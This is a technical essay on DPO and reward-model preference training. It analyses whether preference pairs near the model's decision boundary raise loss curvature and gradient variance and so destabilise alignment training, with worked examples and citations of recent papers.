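# Preference pairs near the decision boundary: gradient variance, loss curvature and whether they destabilise alignment training

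## What is learned from a preference pair, and where is the decision boundary?

Preference alignment trains a language model on comparisons between responses to make it more helpful, honest or safe. It usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected by human annotators or another language model. Some researchers advise discarding pairs on which the model being trained is undecided, because they expect these pairs to make training unstable. Whether they are right depends on what the model learns from a pair and what "undecided" means.

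### From a comparison to a loss

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give an example from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response runs to 356 words and lists factors to consider. The other takes 53 words to answer that it depends on the person's taste. The annotators disagreed. Suppose that they split evenly and that the dataset records the long answer as chosen. (The scores given for this pair below are illustrative.)

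The standard way to turn such a comparison into mathematics is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score $r$ and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The margin, $m$, is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model confidence, $p = \sigma(m)$, is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, or logistic, function. If a model scores the long necklace answer at 1.2 and the short one at 0.4, the margin is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.69. The decision boundary lies at $m = 0$, where $p$ is one half. The model ranks the two responses as the label does when $m$ is positive and in the opposite order when $m$ is negative.

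A reward model is a language model adapted to output one such score. Developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(m)$ over the dataset, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives in the equivalent form $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The loss is 0.37 for the necklace pair, and would be 0.69 at the boundary and 2.13 at a margin of −2. A wider margin always lowers the loss, but never to zero. In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

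### DPO and its reference model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF: earn as much reward as possible while staying close to a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

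$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Let $\ell(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response: its log-probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, minus its log-probability under the reference model. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the margin becomes

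$$m = \beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)],$$

and DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$ as before, this time by changing the language model $\pi_\theta$ itself. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response its implicit reward.

Suppose the reference model gives the long necklace answer a log-probability of −410 and the short one −70, because long texts always have low probabilities. After some training, the figures are −406 and −74, so the log-ratios are +4 and −4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.4, the margin is 0.8, and $p$ is again 0.69. The model is still far more likely to write the short answer than the long one. In DPO, $p$ measures how far training has shifted the relative odds of the two responses from those of the reference model, not which response the model is more likely to write. A DPO model is therefore "undecided"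 on a pair when training has not changed those relative odds.

The value of $p$ also depends on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation, and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 0.01. A shift in log-probabilities that gives $p = 0.98$ at $\beta = 0.5$ gives $p = 0.52$ at $\beta = 0.01$. A cut-off such as "discard pairs with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6" therefore covers a different range of shifts in runs with different $\beta$.

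### An undecided model and divided annotators

The annotators also have a boundary, separate from the model's. Let the true preference probability, $q$, be the share of annotators, or of repeated judgements, that would give the recorded label. For the necklace pair, $q$ is one half. It is 1 if the annotators are unanimous and the label is right, and near 0 if the dataset has the label backwards. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct labels during training, likewise distinguishes reliable, reversed and ambiguous pairs.

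$p$ and $q$ often differ, so a pair can have $p$ near one half when $q$ is not. One example is the chat portion of *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. Its builders had a model write a correct answer, then produced the rejected answer by injecting factual errors into it. Human annotators checked both versions, and only 183 of 519 prompts were kept. Anyone who spots the errors knows which answer is better, so $q$ is close to 1. A reward model that doesn't detect them will score the two almost identical texts about the same, so its $p$ will be near one half. Reward models can also be clearly wrong on pairs where people agree. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a check on 50 comparisons drawn from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. The majority view of three annotators matched the benchmark's label in 98% of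 them.

In the reverse case, the model is confident but people are divided. Malik and colleagues test for this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good and a large margin between them would be arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues found the problem in ordinary preference data. One strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most called the pair a tie. The reward models were about as confident on pairs where annotators took opposite sides as on pairs where annotators agreed. Such splits occurred in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a second dataset. Few seem to come from carelessness, since more than three quarters involved matters on which reasonable people differ, such as length, complexity or an underspecified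 prompt.

The labels are part of the explanation. If each annotator's vote entered training separately, the expected loss on a pair would be lowest at $p = q$, and a well-fitted model would reproduce the split. But training usually keeps only the majority's choice, which erases the split. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all the votes, it became less decisive on ties, from 0.66 to 0.58 on MultiPref, but also on agreed preferences, from 0.79 to 0.67, and it still failed to tell divided pairs from agreed ones.

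The two conditions call for different treatment. When the model is undecided but the annotators agree, the model can learn from the pair. When the annotators are evenly divided, there is no shared preference to learn, however confident the model is. Each update changes $p$, but $q$ changes only if the annotators or their instructions change.

### Every DPO pair starts on the boundary

Rafailov and colleagues start the trained model and the reference model from the same SFT weights. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) documents that two common training libraries, LLaMA-Factory and TRL, also use a frozen copy of the initial model as the reference unless the user specifies another. Both log-ratios are therefore exactly zero when training begins, so every pair in the dataset has $m = 0$, $p = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.69, whether its annotators were unanimous or evenly split.

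At the first step, then, all pairs are equally near the model's boundary. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-DPO* that early training therefore treats pairs almost uniformly, because DPO scales each pair's push on the model by a weight, $1-p$, that starts at about 0.5 for all of them. The direction of the push still differs between pairs. In the simplified model of DPO that Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, that direction is the difference between the features of the two responses, which can vary a great deal from pair to pair even while every margin is zero.

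Standard DPO starts with every pair at a margin of zero, where $p$ is one half. If $p$ near one half were dangerous in itself, DPO's first steps would be its most dangerous. A filter based on $p$ also can't distinguish between pairs until some training has taken place. Other set-ups avoid the zero start. Pan and colleagues deliberately use a reference model that differs from the starting model. SimPO, a variant with no reference model, computes its margin from the average log-probability per token, so pairs are spread out from the beginning. The scores of a separate reward model are also spread out from the beginning.

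### What happens in a training step

Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimiser moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient norm is the gradient's length as a vector. The learning rate sets the size of the move and is very small in preference training. The DPO paper uses one millionth, reached by a warm-up over the first 150 steps.

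Each training step computes the gradient on a small random sample of the dataset, called a mini-batch, because using the whole dataset would take too much computation. Rafailov and colleagues used mini-batches of 64 pairs. The gradient therefore varies from sample to sample, and its spread around the average is the gradient variance. This term is incomplete unless the source of randomness is named, because there are several. The gradient depends on which pairs are in the mini-batch and on which annotator labelled each pair, since the opposite label reverses the gradient's direction. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, it also depends on which reasoning is sampled. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) attributes high variance to using one reasoning trace to represent all the possible ones. This can happen even when no annotator doubts which response in the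 pair is better.

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where it is high, a step of ordinary length can overshoot the bottom of a valley in the loss and land partway up the other side. We can measure curvature in the margin, which gives one number per pair, or in the parameters, where it differs by direction. Neither kind is random. Even where the loss curves steeply, updates have no noise if the gradient is known exactly, so a claim that high curvature causes noisy updates needs a separate argument.

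### The claim, taken apart

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Are Created Equal*, put the case against undecided pairs most directly. In its strongest form it runs like this. The loss is most sharply curved where $p$ is near one half. Small changes there produce large and erratic gradients, the erratic gradients disturb training, and the aligned model suffers. Developers should therefore filter these pairs out. Each step can be tested separately:

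1. Pairs with $p$ near one half have higher curvature than other pairs, in the parameters as well as in the margin.
2. Their higher curvature makes their gradients noisier, for some stated source of randomness.
3. The noise survives averaging over a mini-batch and visibly disturbs the run.
4. A model trained on these pairs ends up worse than one trained on the same number of other pairs.
5. The damage comes from $p$ being near one half, and not from something that tends to accompany it, such as wrong labels or near-identical responses.

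If one of these fails, filtering may still help, but for a different reason. The starting intuition is also not universal. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, raise the opposite concern, arguing that prompts whose response pairs all have preference probabilities near one half yield gradients too small to be of much use.

Some of the evidence cited for the claim concerns other kinds of pair. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, write that difficult pairs "can destabilize training and harm alignment", but they define difficulty by the gap between two ratings from a language-model judge, which need not match $p$ or $q$. Gao and colleagues define it by a high loss on held-out pairs. Loss rises as $p$ falls, so their hardest pairs are those the model ranks most wrongly, which lie on the wrong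 side of the boundary and far from it.

"Destabilise" has several meanings as well. It can refer to gradient spikes, which are training steps whose gradient norm is far above the recent median. It can also mean that the finished model is worse, for example because it wins fewer comparisons on a benchmark, or that it has lost safe behaviour and begins to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. A run can recover from a gradient spike with no lasting effect, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests even if no spikes occurred during training.

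## How do the gradient, the curvature and the noise change near the boundary?

The first two steps of the claim are that pairs with $p$ near one half have higher curvature, and that this curvature makes their gradients noisier. The first step follows from calculus when curvature is measured with respect to the margin. Curvature with respect to the model's parameters also depends on the two responses. How noisy the gradients are depends on which quantities are treated as random.

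### Slope and curvature in the margin

The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, or $p(1-p)$. The loss $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ therefore has the derivatives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{d^2\ell}{dm^2} = p(1-p).$$

The slope is negative because the loss falls as the margin grows. Its size, $1-p$, is the probability the model gives to the opposite label, and DPO weights each pair's contribution to the gradient by this amount. The curvature in the margin, $p(1-p)$, is the rate at which that weight falls as the margin grows.

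| Margin $m$ | Confidence $p$ | Loss | Slope size $1-p$ | Curvature $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slope is largest when the model is confidently wrong, and a pair at $m=-3$ gets almost twice the weight of a pair on the boundary. The curvature is largest on the boundary, at $m=0$, and falls off equally on both sides, so a confident error has the same low curvature as an equally confident success. The peak is broad, and at a margin of 1 or −1 the curvature is still 79% of its maximum.

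Gradients at the boundary are therefore large only compared with those from pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rely on that comparison when they recommend training on pairs with small margins. They first say that the weight is largest at a margin of zero, then show that it tends to 1 for large negative margins, and finally dismiss negative margins as undesirable. But their selection rule keeps the pairs with the lowest signed margins, so it selects any pairs that the scoring model ranks wrongly before the others. Some of the pairs they select as boundary cases could be confident errors.

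Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, acknowledge that the slope and the curvature peak in different places. To favour strong corrections while avoiding high curvature, they propose to score each pair by the squared slope divided by the curvature. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score simplifies to

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} = e^{-m}.$$

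It falls steadily as the margin grows, from 20 at $m=-3$ to 1 at the boundary and 0.05 at $m=3$. Dividing by the curvature stretches the scale but leaves the pairs in the order that the slope alone would give, with no special penalty at the boundary. (The version that Wu and colleagues use in training adds such ratios for the two responses separately and divides by length, which can change the order.)

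In DPO, the slope and curvature also depend on $\beta$. With respect to the difference between the two log-ratios, the slope is $\beta(1-p)$ and the curvature is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$. For plain DPO, the bounds in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) are $\beta$ for the slope and $\beta^2/4$ for the curvature, which is 0.0025 at $\beta=0.1$. That paper treats the low bound as a sign that the loss is well behaved. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) adds that the gradient norm is exactly proportional to $\beta$ when training begins. Two runs with different $\beta$ can therefore have very different gradient norms even when every pair in both is on the boundary.

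### From the margin to the model's parameters

Let $\nabla m$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

Curvature in the parameters takes a whole table of second derivatives, the Hessian, with one row and one column per parameter. The product rule gives it two terms:

$$\nabla^2 \ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top} - (1-p)\,\nabla^2 m.$$

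Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) write the Hessian in this form in *LSC-DPO*. The first term contains the curvature from the table above and acts only along $\nabla m$, with strength $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$. The second term exists because the margin is a curved function of the parameters. Its weight, $1-p$, is largest on confident errors, not at the boundary. Both terms shrink to zero as $p$ approaches 1, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) warns that the resulting flatness may stall training.

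Theorists often work with models in which the second term vanishes. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes a log-linear model, where the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. The margin is then a linear function of the parameters, so $\nabla^2 m$ is zero, and among pairs with equally long $\nabla m$ the curvature does peak at the boundary. A real language model produces one token at a time, and each token has its own normalising sum that depends on the text before it. These sums don't cancel between two different responses.

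Measurements suggest that the second term is large in practice. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) estimated the loss curvature in the final layer of a DPO-trained model. The strongest upward curvature was 149.6, and the strongest downward curvature was nearly as large, at −143.1. The downward curvature must come from the second term, because the first is a square multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is positive. Other layers may behave differently, but the peak of $p(1-p)$ alone does not locate the peak of a real model's curvature.

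The size of $\nabla m$ also matters. Moving a pair from the boundary to the far wrong side can at most double its weight, from 0.5 to 1, but $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ varies by more than a factor of two between ordinary pairs. Cho and colleagues measured this norm for 1,984 pairs on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using margins based on the average log-probability per token. Its standard deviation was 0.78 on a log scale. If the scale uses natural logarithms, a pair one standard deviation above the middle has 2.2 times the usual norm. The first term of the Hessian scales with the square of the norm, so it is 4.8 times as large.

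A pair on which the model is confident can have higher first-term curvature than a pair on the boundary. With the usual squared norm set to 1, a boundary pair with the usual norm has a first-term curvature of 0.25. A pair with $p = 0.9$ and a norm one standard deviation higher has a squared norm of 4.8, so its first-term curvature is $0.09 \times 4.8$, or 0.43.

Response length is one reason for such differences. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so longer responses can have larger gradients. Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients, and that limit grows in proportion to length.

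The gradient can also grow as pairs leave the boundary. Qu and colleagues tracked a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The average of $p(1-p)$ was 0.250 over the first 83 steps and 0.237 over the rest, while the average gradient norm tripled from 29.9 to 90.3. They computed $p$ from the average margin of each mini-batch, so the values for individual pairs may have been more spread out. But the weight on a pair's gradient starts at 0.5 and can at most double, so most of the increase must have come from $\nabla m$, which either grew or cancelled less between the pairs in a batch.

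In a second run, Qu and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the average margin near a small target. The average of $p(1-p)$ stayed higher than in the first run, at 0.244, and the gradient norm rose less, to 73.4. This is weak evidence that gradients are small near the boundary, because the method lowers $\beta$ when margins grow too large, and a lower $\beta$ directly shrinks the gradient. Still, if closeness to the boundary produced large gradients, we would expect the norm to have risen more.

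Near-identical responses are the clearest case of a small $\nabla m$. In DPO,

$$\nabla m = \beta\,[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)].$$

If two responses are the same up to some word, the parts of their gradients that come from the shared words are also the same and cancel exactly. After that, the contexts differ a little, and the remaining parts tend to largely cancel. In the simplified model of Cai and colleagues, $\nabla m$ is zero when the two responses have the same features.

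When a model doesn't detect the factual error in an RM-Bench pair, $p$ is near one half, where the curvature in the margin is greatest. But if $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ is a tenth of its usual value, the gradient is a tenth as large as for other pairs on the boundary, so the pair barely changes the model. The first term of the Hessian is a hundredth as large. Similar wording doesn't guarantee a small $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$, because changing one word early in a response can alter the probability of everything after it.

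### Noise from labels, weights and directions

The analysis so far has not included randomness, but gradients vary in at least three ways during preference training: the label on a given pair could have been different, and both the weight $1-p$ and $\nabla m$ differ between pairs.

Start with a single pair and let only the label vary. With the recorded label, the gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla m$. Reversing the label changes the margin to $-m$ and the confidence to $1-p$, so the gradient becomes $+p\,\nabla m$. A share $q$ of annotators would give the recorded label, which makes the average gradient

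$$-q(1-p)\nabla m + (1-q)\,p\,\nabla m = (p-q)\,\nabla m.$$

The two possible gradients differ by exactly $\nabla m$, whatever the value of $p$. A quantity that takes two values a distance $d$ apart, with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, has variance $q(1-q)d^2$. Summed over all parameters, the variance from random labels is therefore

$$q(1-q)\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2.$$

This noise comes from disagreement among annotators and does not depend on the model's confidence. Suppose seven annotators in ten would give the recorded label, so $q = 0.7$. If the model is undecided, every label produces a push of $0.5\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ in either direction. If $p = 0.95$, seven labels in ten produce a push of only $0.05\lVert\nabla m\rVert$, and the other three produce a push of $0.95\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ in the opposite direction. The standard deviation is $0.46\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ in both cases.

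The average push does depend on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$. The model then already matches the annotators, and each update is pure noise. An evenly split pair reaches this point on the model's boundary, at $p = 0.5$, while a pair with $q = 0.9$ reaches it at $p = 0.9$. On the boundary, the second pair has an average push of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the signal is larger than the noise.

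Curvature and noise are easy to confuse because, when $p = q$, the label variance becomes $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$, which is also the strength of the first term of the Hessian (an instance of a general result about Fisher information). If a model's confidence always matched the split among annotators, the pairs near its boundary would have the noisiest labels. But the model's confidence often differs from that split, as with the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, or at the start of standard DPO.

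Most datasets also store only one label per pair and reuse it whenever the pair comes up. Label noise therefore makes different pairs push the model in conflicting directions, rather than making the gradient on a single pair switch between two values from step to step.

The same cancellation explains why Guo and colleagues found small gradients for prompts whose response pairs all have $p$ near one half. They average the gradient over many pairs of responses to the same prompt, so contributions with weight one half in opposite directions cancel. A single labelled pair on the boundary still has a weight of one half.

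With the labels fixed, pairs near the boundary have similar weights. The weight changes with the margin at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is never more than a quarter, so two pairs whose margins differ by 0.4 can differ in weight by at most 0.1. If the margins have a standard deviation of 0.2 around zero, the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.05, and if the margins are also normally distributed, 95% of the weights fall between 0.40 and 0.60. This variation is small even though the weight is most sensitive to the margin near the boundary. The same spread of margins around $m = 3$ would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.01.

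Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, write that margins fluctuating near zero make the weight "vary widely between values near 0 and 1", but margins near zero cannot produce weights that extreme. A weight of 0.95 requires a margin of about −3, and a weight of 0.05 requires one of about 3. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 that they used, the two responses' log-ratios would have to differ by about 30 in one direction or the other. If the log-ratios typically differ by 2, the margins are around 0.2 and the weights stay close to one half.

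The remaining source of variation is $\nabla m$, whose length and direction differ from pair to pair. If the weight $w = 1-p$ is independent of $\nabla m$, the variance of the gradient across pairs splits into two parts:

$$\bar{w}^2\, V + \mathrm{Var}(w)\; \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight and $V$ is the variance of $\nabla m$, summed over all parameters. The first part comes from differences in $\nabla m$ and the second from differences in weight.

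Comparing them requires knowing how closely the pairs' gradients align. Cho and colleagues measured the cosine between each pair's $\nabla m$ and the average over its mini-batch, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The median was 0.084. In a batch of 64 pairs, equally long gradients at right angles to one another would have a cosine of 0.125 with their average, because each is part of that average. The gradients in these batches therefore had very little direction in common, and $V$ is close to the full $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$.

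With an average weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the multipliers of the two parts are 0.25 and 0.0025, so differences in $\nabla m$ contribute about a hundred times as much variance as differences in weight. Even if the margins had a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the weights would be about 0.21, and differences in $\nabla m$ would still contribute nearly six times as much.

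The first part does depend on $p$, through the square of the weight. For a group of pairs with the same margin and similar $\nabla m$, it is $0.25V$ on the boundary, $0.91V$ at $m=-3$ and $0.002V$ at $m=3$. Pairs near the boundary are much noisier than pairs the model has already learned, but much less noisy than pairs it confidently gets wrong. Averaging over a mini-batch of 64 independent pairs divides each of these variances by 64.

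### The DPO gradient field

An early attempt to map where DPO's gradients are large and small came from Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They treat the loss as a function of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is the chosen response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The second, $x_2$, is the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss becomes $-\log\frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta+x_2^\beta}$, and its derivatives, rewritten in terms of $p$, are

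$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta(1-p)}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta(1-p)}{x_2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of the derivative with respect to $x_2$. Once training has made $x_1$ larger than $x_2$, the loss is therefore more sensitive to the rejected response than to the chosen one. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. They say this is why models trained with DPO learn to avoid bad answers more readily than to produce good ones.

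Feng and colleagues also connect the field to instability. Its arrows differ greatly in length and direction across the plane, so models that start in different places may end up in different places, and a poorly fine-tuned model may start in a bad place. This claim concerns where training ends, not noisy updates near the boundary. On the boundary itself, where $x_1 = x_2 = x$, both derivatives have size $\beta/(2x)$, so the arrows are long when $x$ is small and short when it is large. The analysis is purely theoretical, and they left experiments for later.

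The imbalance between the two responses appears only when the loss's sensitivity is measured with respect to probabilities rather than log-probabilities. In the necklace example from the first section, training multiplied the long answer's probability by about 55 and the short one's by about 0.018. By Feng and colleagues' measure, which uses probabilities, the loss is about 3,000 times as sensitive to the short, rejected answer as to the long one. With respect to log-probabilities, the derivatives are $-\beta(1-p)$ for the long answer and $\beta(1-p)$ for the short one, so they always have the same size.

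For their plot, Feng and colleagues set both reference probabilities to 1, which amounts to having no reference model. The starting positions therefore differ from those in standard DPO, where every pair starts at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, however good or bad the fine-tuned model is.

Later work moved from probabilities to the parameters that training actually changes. Both responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers one can drag the other along. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. For DPO, one small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by approximately

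$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx \eta\beta(1-p)\,(\lVert a\rVert^2 - a\cdot b), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx \eta\beta(1-p)\,(a\cdot b - \lVert b\rVert^2).$$

If the two gradients overlap so much that $a\cdot b$ exceeds $\lVert a\rVert^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely even though the margin grows, which is called likelihood displacement. Feng and colleagues had suggested informally that raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's partly counteract each other when the responses are similar. The newer formula gives the exact condition. Because $p$ appears only in the common factor, confidence affects how fast the two probabilities change but not whether each rises or falls.

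*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models the push against a rejected response as gradient descent with a negative learning rate, and finds that this makes errors grow along directions of high curvature. In this analysis, curvature does harm because the learning rate is negative, which is the case for rejected responses whether or not their pair is near the boundary.

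Feng also co-wrote a later paper, *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026), which examines whether DPO's gradients are large where the model still ranks responses wrongly. It counts a pair as correctly ranked when the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. DPO's weight doesn't follow this ranking. In the necklace example, the weight has already dropped to 0.31, although the model is still far more likely to write the rejected answer. Deng and colleagues call this underfitting, and they call a large weight on a correctly ranked pair overfitting.

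The example also shows that their criterion counts against long answers even when the long answers are better. Their method reduces this problem by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

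## Does high curvature make a pair risky to train on, or worth training on?

The curvature of the loss with respect to the margin, $p(1-p)$, is highest when the model is undecided between the two responses. Wu and colleagues consider such pairs risky and aim to keep them out of training. Statisticians who design experiments, by contrast, look for high values of the same quantity because it measures how much a comparison reveals. Both views are mathematically sound. In practice, the risk depends on the size of the training steps, and the value of the information depends on how much the annotators agree.

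### How long a step is too long?

The warning about curvature comes from gradient descent on a quadratic loss, $L(x)=\frac{\lambda}{2}x^2$, whose curvature is $\lambda$ everywhere. The gradient is $\lambda x$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameter from $x$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the bottom. At 1.5, each step also halves the distance but overshoots to the other side. At 2.5, each step overshoots and ends one and a half times as far from the bottom as it started. Training diverges when $\eta\lambda$ is above 2. In a model with many parameters, $\lambda$ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which researchers call the sharpness.

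For plain gradient descent on a single pair, the curvature is $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$ if we ignore the curvature of the margin itself. Guo and colleagues trained with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which is typical for DPO and puts the stability threshold at a curvature of four million. A pair on the boundary reaches this threshold when $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ is 4,000, and a pair with $p=0.9$ reaches it at about 6,700. This difference in confidence therefore affects whether the step is stable only if the norm falls between those two figures. In the DPO run that Qu and colleagues tracked, the gradient norm of a batch averaged between 30 and 90. Single pairs have larger gradients than their average does, but they would have to be much larger to reach the threshold.

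The logistic loss is also gentler than a quadratic, because its curvature fades within a few units of margin on either side of zero and its slope never exceeds 1. If a pair has one fixed label and the margin is linear in the parameters, a step on that pair cannot overshoot, because a wider margin always lowers the loss. Overshooting requires an opposing gradient. If the dataset contains the necklace pair equally often with each label, the average loss is lowest at a margin of zero, and each step changes the margin by $\eta\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2(\tfrac12-p)$. The zero margin is stable as long as $\eta\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$ stays below 8. At 12, the quadratic rule predicts divergence, but the margin ends up alternating between −2.6 and 2.6.

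### Large steps in logistic regression

In logistic regression, the margin is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training usually starts with every weight at zero, so all pairs start at $p = 0.5$, as they do in DPO. If high curvature at the boundary made large steps destabilise training, we should see that in this setting.

The outcome depends on whether the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights gives every pair a positive margin. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) recounts proofs that gradient descent on separable data can converge with any learning rate, and that a large one can speed it up despite the instability. *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (2024) reports that the loss oscillates when the learning rate exceeds the classical threshold, but still converges. According to *Large Stepsizes Accelerate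 Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025), the number of steps needed to bring the loss down to $\varepsilon$ can grow roughly as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with a large learning rate, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ with a small one. For a loss of 0.0001, that is on the order of 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Gradient descent can behave much worse when the data are not separable. The same paper cites constructed examples in which gradient descent with a large learning rate never converges, even though that rate would be stable close to the minimum. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work documenting cycles and chaotic behaviour.

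A preference dataset stops being separable when the same comparison appears with both labels, or when similar pairs carry conflicting labels that the model can't tell apart. Long steps thus do lasting damage in logistic regression when labels conflict, which depends on $q$. An undecided model is not enough, since separable data also start at the point of highest curvature. (A large language model may have enough parameters to fit every label, wrong ones included, and its data would then be separable in practice.)

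### Adam, clipping and batches

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient and adds momentum by averaging over recent steps. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the threshold for this case. It applies to the sharpness after Adam's divisors have rescaled the Hessian, and equals

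$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\omega\right)\frac{1+b}{1-b},$$

where $\omega$ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and $b$ is the momentum parameter. At the common value $b=0.9$, the second factor is 19, so the threshold for a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ is 76 million. But the rescaled sharpness is usually much higher than the plain one. In a model with billions of parameters, a typical entry of the gradient is far below 1, and dividing by it enlarges the curvature.

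Adam also weakens the protection that a small $\beta$ gives. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, Adam's divisors shrink by that factor too, so the steps stay the same length. Under plain gradient descent, the part of the curvature that peaks at the boundary shrinks with $\beta^2$. Under Adam, it shrinks only with $\beta$, and the part from the margin's curvature does not shrink.

Gradient clipping limits the effect of a single bad batch by scaling down any gradient whose norm exceeds a cap, often 1. In a run with norms like those Qu and colleagues recorded, a cap of 1 would scale practically every gradient down to the same length. A spike in the recorded norm would then not make the step longer, though the step could still go in a bad direction.

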